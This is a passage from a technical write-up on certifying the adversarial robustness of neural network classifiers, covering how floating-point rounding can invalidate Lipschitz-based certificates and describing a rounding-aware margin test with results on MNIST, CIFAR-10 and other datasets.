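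To make this provable, they replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and ordinary computer arithmetic with exact fractions. The fractions would soon grow very long, so the program cuts them to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method whose estimates never fall below the true root. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

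| Dataset | Radius | Certified robust accuracy | Difference from the GloRo program | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | −0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

Requiring a proof therefore eliminated very few certificates. Once the bounds are computed, certifying each output takes about 8 milliseconds. But the certifier accepts only dense ReLU networks without biases, and the CIFAR-10 network of this kind classified just 57.7% of unaltered images correctly. The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers.

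### Rounding in the certifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 of them, so each operation can introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors in a certifier. They looked for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, then searched the representable numbers just inside the computed radius for an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. For random linear classifiers, whose radius formula is exact in theory, the attack succeeded more than half the time. On a neural network certified by a formal verifier, it succeeded for up to 15% of the MNIST images tested.

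These rates apply when the length of the change is also computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round it down. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the rates were lower but still above zero.

The error depends on the model and on the number of inputs and operations, so shortening every radius by a small fixed amount doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues still found successful attacks within some radii after reducing them by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The certifier can then use the lower limit of the radius.

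### Rounding in the network

Exact arithmetic in the certifier doesn't help if the network itself rounds. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and float32 keeps only 24. Subtracting before adding gives 1. The same network can therefore give different logits on different hardware, or from one run to the next if parallel processors add numbers in a varying order.

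Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier's result can be correct for a network computed in real numbers but wrong for the same network once deployed. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. They conclude that verification must take the deployment environment into account.

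Small rounding errors can make a certificate based on layer norms false, even though the product of the norms usually overestimates the network's sensitivity. Murray found false certificates for all three networks from the verified certifier's evaluation, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search found no altered image that refuted a test image's certificate.

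Murray then chose biases that made the rounding errors about a million times larger but left the layer norms unchanged. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier's method still certified 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, he found an altered image within that distance that the network put in another class. The same approach refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds, since the search can miss such images.

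### Adding rounding errors to the margin test

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can make the logits jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts two error terms from the margin. For every rival class, the test requires

computed margin − L × ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where ε is the radius to certify and L limits how fast the exact gap between the two logits can change. E₀ bounds the rounding error in that gap at the original input, and E₁ bounds it at every input within distance ε. The proof has three steps:

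1. At the original input, the exact margin is at least the computed margin minus E₀.
2. Moving the input by at most ε lowers the exact margin by at most L × ε.
3. At the new input, the computed margin is at least the exact margin minus E₁.

The program calculates both error terms layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by little more than its norm and adds new rounding error. The new error grows with the number of terms in each sum and the length of the vector entering the layer. In the first layer of Murray's CIFAR-10 network, each sum has 3,072 terms and the vector's length is typically about 29, so the bound on the new error is about 0.005 times the norm of the matrix of absolute weights.

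The method also checks that no intermediate result exceeds the largest number the network's number format can store. If all the checks pass, Murray's theorem guarantees the same class for every input within ε that the format can represent. The theorem requires standard rounding, as well as activation functions that introduce no rounding error, such as ReLU.

The error terms are worst-case bounds and can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, a user can run the network on each test image in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and measure how much the float32 values differ from the float64 ones. The user can also measure the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network. Using these measurements makes the error terms smaller without weakening the proof.

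The table shows certified robust accuracy and the average time per input. HIGGS contains particle physics measurements, and its radius applies after rescaling each measurement to a standard spread. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset and radius | Exact network assumed | Float32 | Float32 with measurements | Time without and with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2.0 and 5.3 ms |
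| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.8 and 9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.7 and 14.3 ms |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4.1 and 13.9 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.5 and 8.0 ms |

Accounting for rounding removed the guarantee for 23 of the 10,000 test images on MNIST and for 1,899 on CIFAR-10. Using the measurements restored it for 1,056 of the CIFAR-10 images. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10 because its images have many components and the certified radius is small, which makes the rounding bound large compared with L × ε. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

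Murray also sped up the norm calculation by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding error. For CIFAR-10, the calculation took 19.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with 19 hours using exact fractions.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theory, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. Murray used generative AI for both the proofs and the code, which is less of a concern for the proofs because Rocq checks each step.

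### Low precision

Many systems train or run networks in formats with fewer digits to save memory and time. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, Murray's certifier certified nothing on any of his networks. The first CIFAR-10 layer adds 3,072 terms, and multiplying that number by the rounding error per operation, 2⁻¹¹, gives 1.5, which makes the error bound useless. Some hardware reduces the error by multiplying float16 numbers but adding the products in float32, a case Murray leaves to future work.

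Low-precision training does not in itself invalidate a certificate, because the theorem depends only on the final weights. But rounding can push the norm of a theoretically orthogonal layer slightly above 1, so the certifier has to bound the norms of the stored weights instead of assuming they are 1.

Converting the weights to a smaller format after training changes the network, so the norms have to be computed again from the converted weights. If the network also rounds its activations, the margin test must include the rounding error. Suppose a layer rounds 1,000 activations to steps of 0.01. Rounding can change each activation by up to 0.005, and the whole vector by up to 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Even if the later layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, this can change the gap between two logits by about 0.22 at the original input and by another 0.22 at the altered one. Together, these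 changes are more than twice the margin of 0.2 that a radius of 0.141 would require without rounding.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses evenly spaced numbers, as a possible way to get guarantees for deployed networks, because its rounding errors can be bounded.

### What a certificate should report

A certificate has to be computed for the deployed model, as Brau and colleagues specify, so it needs to identify that model exactly, for example by a checksum of the weight file. Fine-tuning, pruning or converting the weights produces a new version, for which the norms have to be recomputed.

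The report should also say how the program bounded each norm and why that bound cannot be smaller than the true norm. Running 100 rounds of power iteration is not enough without a correction for the remaining error. For convolutions, the report should give the padding, stride and image size used in the calculation. For the radius, it should give the distance measure and input scale.

Finally, the report should name the number format, rounding rules and software of both the certifier and the network. Murray found that the widely used TensorFlow library replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, which breaks the rounding rules his main theorem assumes. He derived larger error terms that cover this behaviour, but Rocq has not checked that extension.
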